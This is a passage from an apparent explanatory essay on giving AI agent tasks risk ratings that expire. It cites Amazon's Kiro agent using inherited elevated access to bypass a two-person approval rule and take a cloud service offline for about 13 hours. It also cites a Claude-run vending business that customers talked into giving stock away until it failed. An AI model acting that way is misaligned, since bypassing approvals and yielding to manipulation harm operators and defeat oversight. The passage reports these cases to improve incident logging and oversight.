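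In other cases, the rating is correct at first, but the deployment later changes. When someone assigned Amazon's Kiro agent to fix a bug, it took on an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Behaviour can also change while the permissions stay the same. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business run by Claude persuaded it to cut its prices to zero and give away stock, until the business went broke. A rating based on the first few days would not have reflected this change.

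The firm should keep old ratings, give each rating an expiry date, and rerate a task sooner if it changes the model, tools, login details or person who approves the work. METR has urged AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To test the ratings, such a log would also need to include the task's rating at the time of each incident and the number of runs that went well.

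These records would show whether the rating or the record-keeping was at fault. Suppose Task C's score is based on email alone. If the firm gives the system telephone access in March and a call causes harm in April, the test should use a new score that includes the telephone. If the system could make calls from the start and the rater overlooked this, the test should count the original score as a failed forecast.
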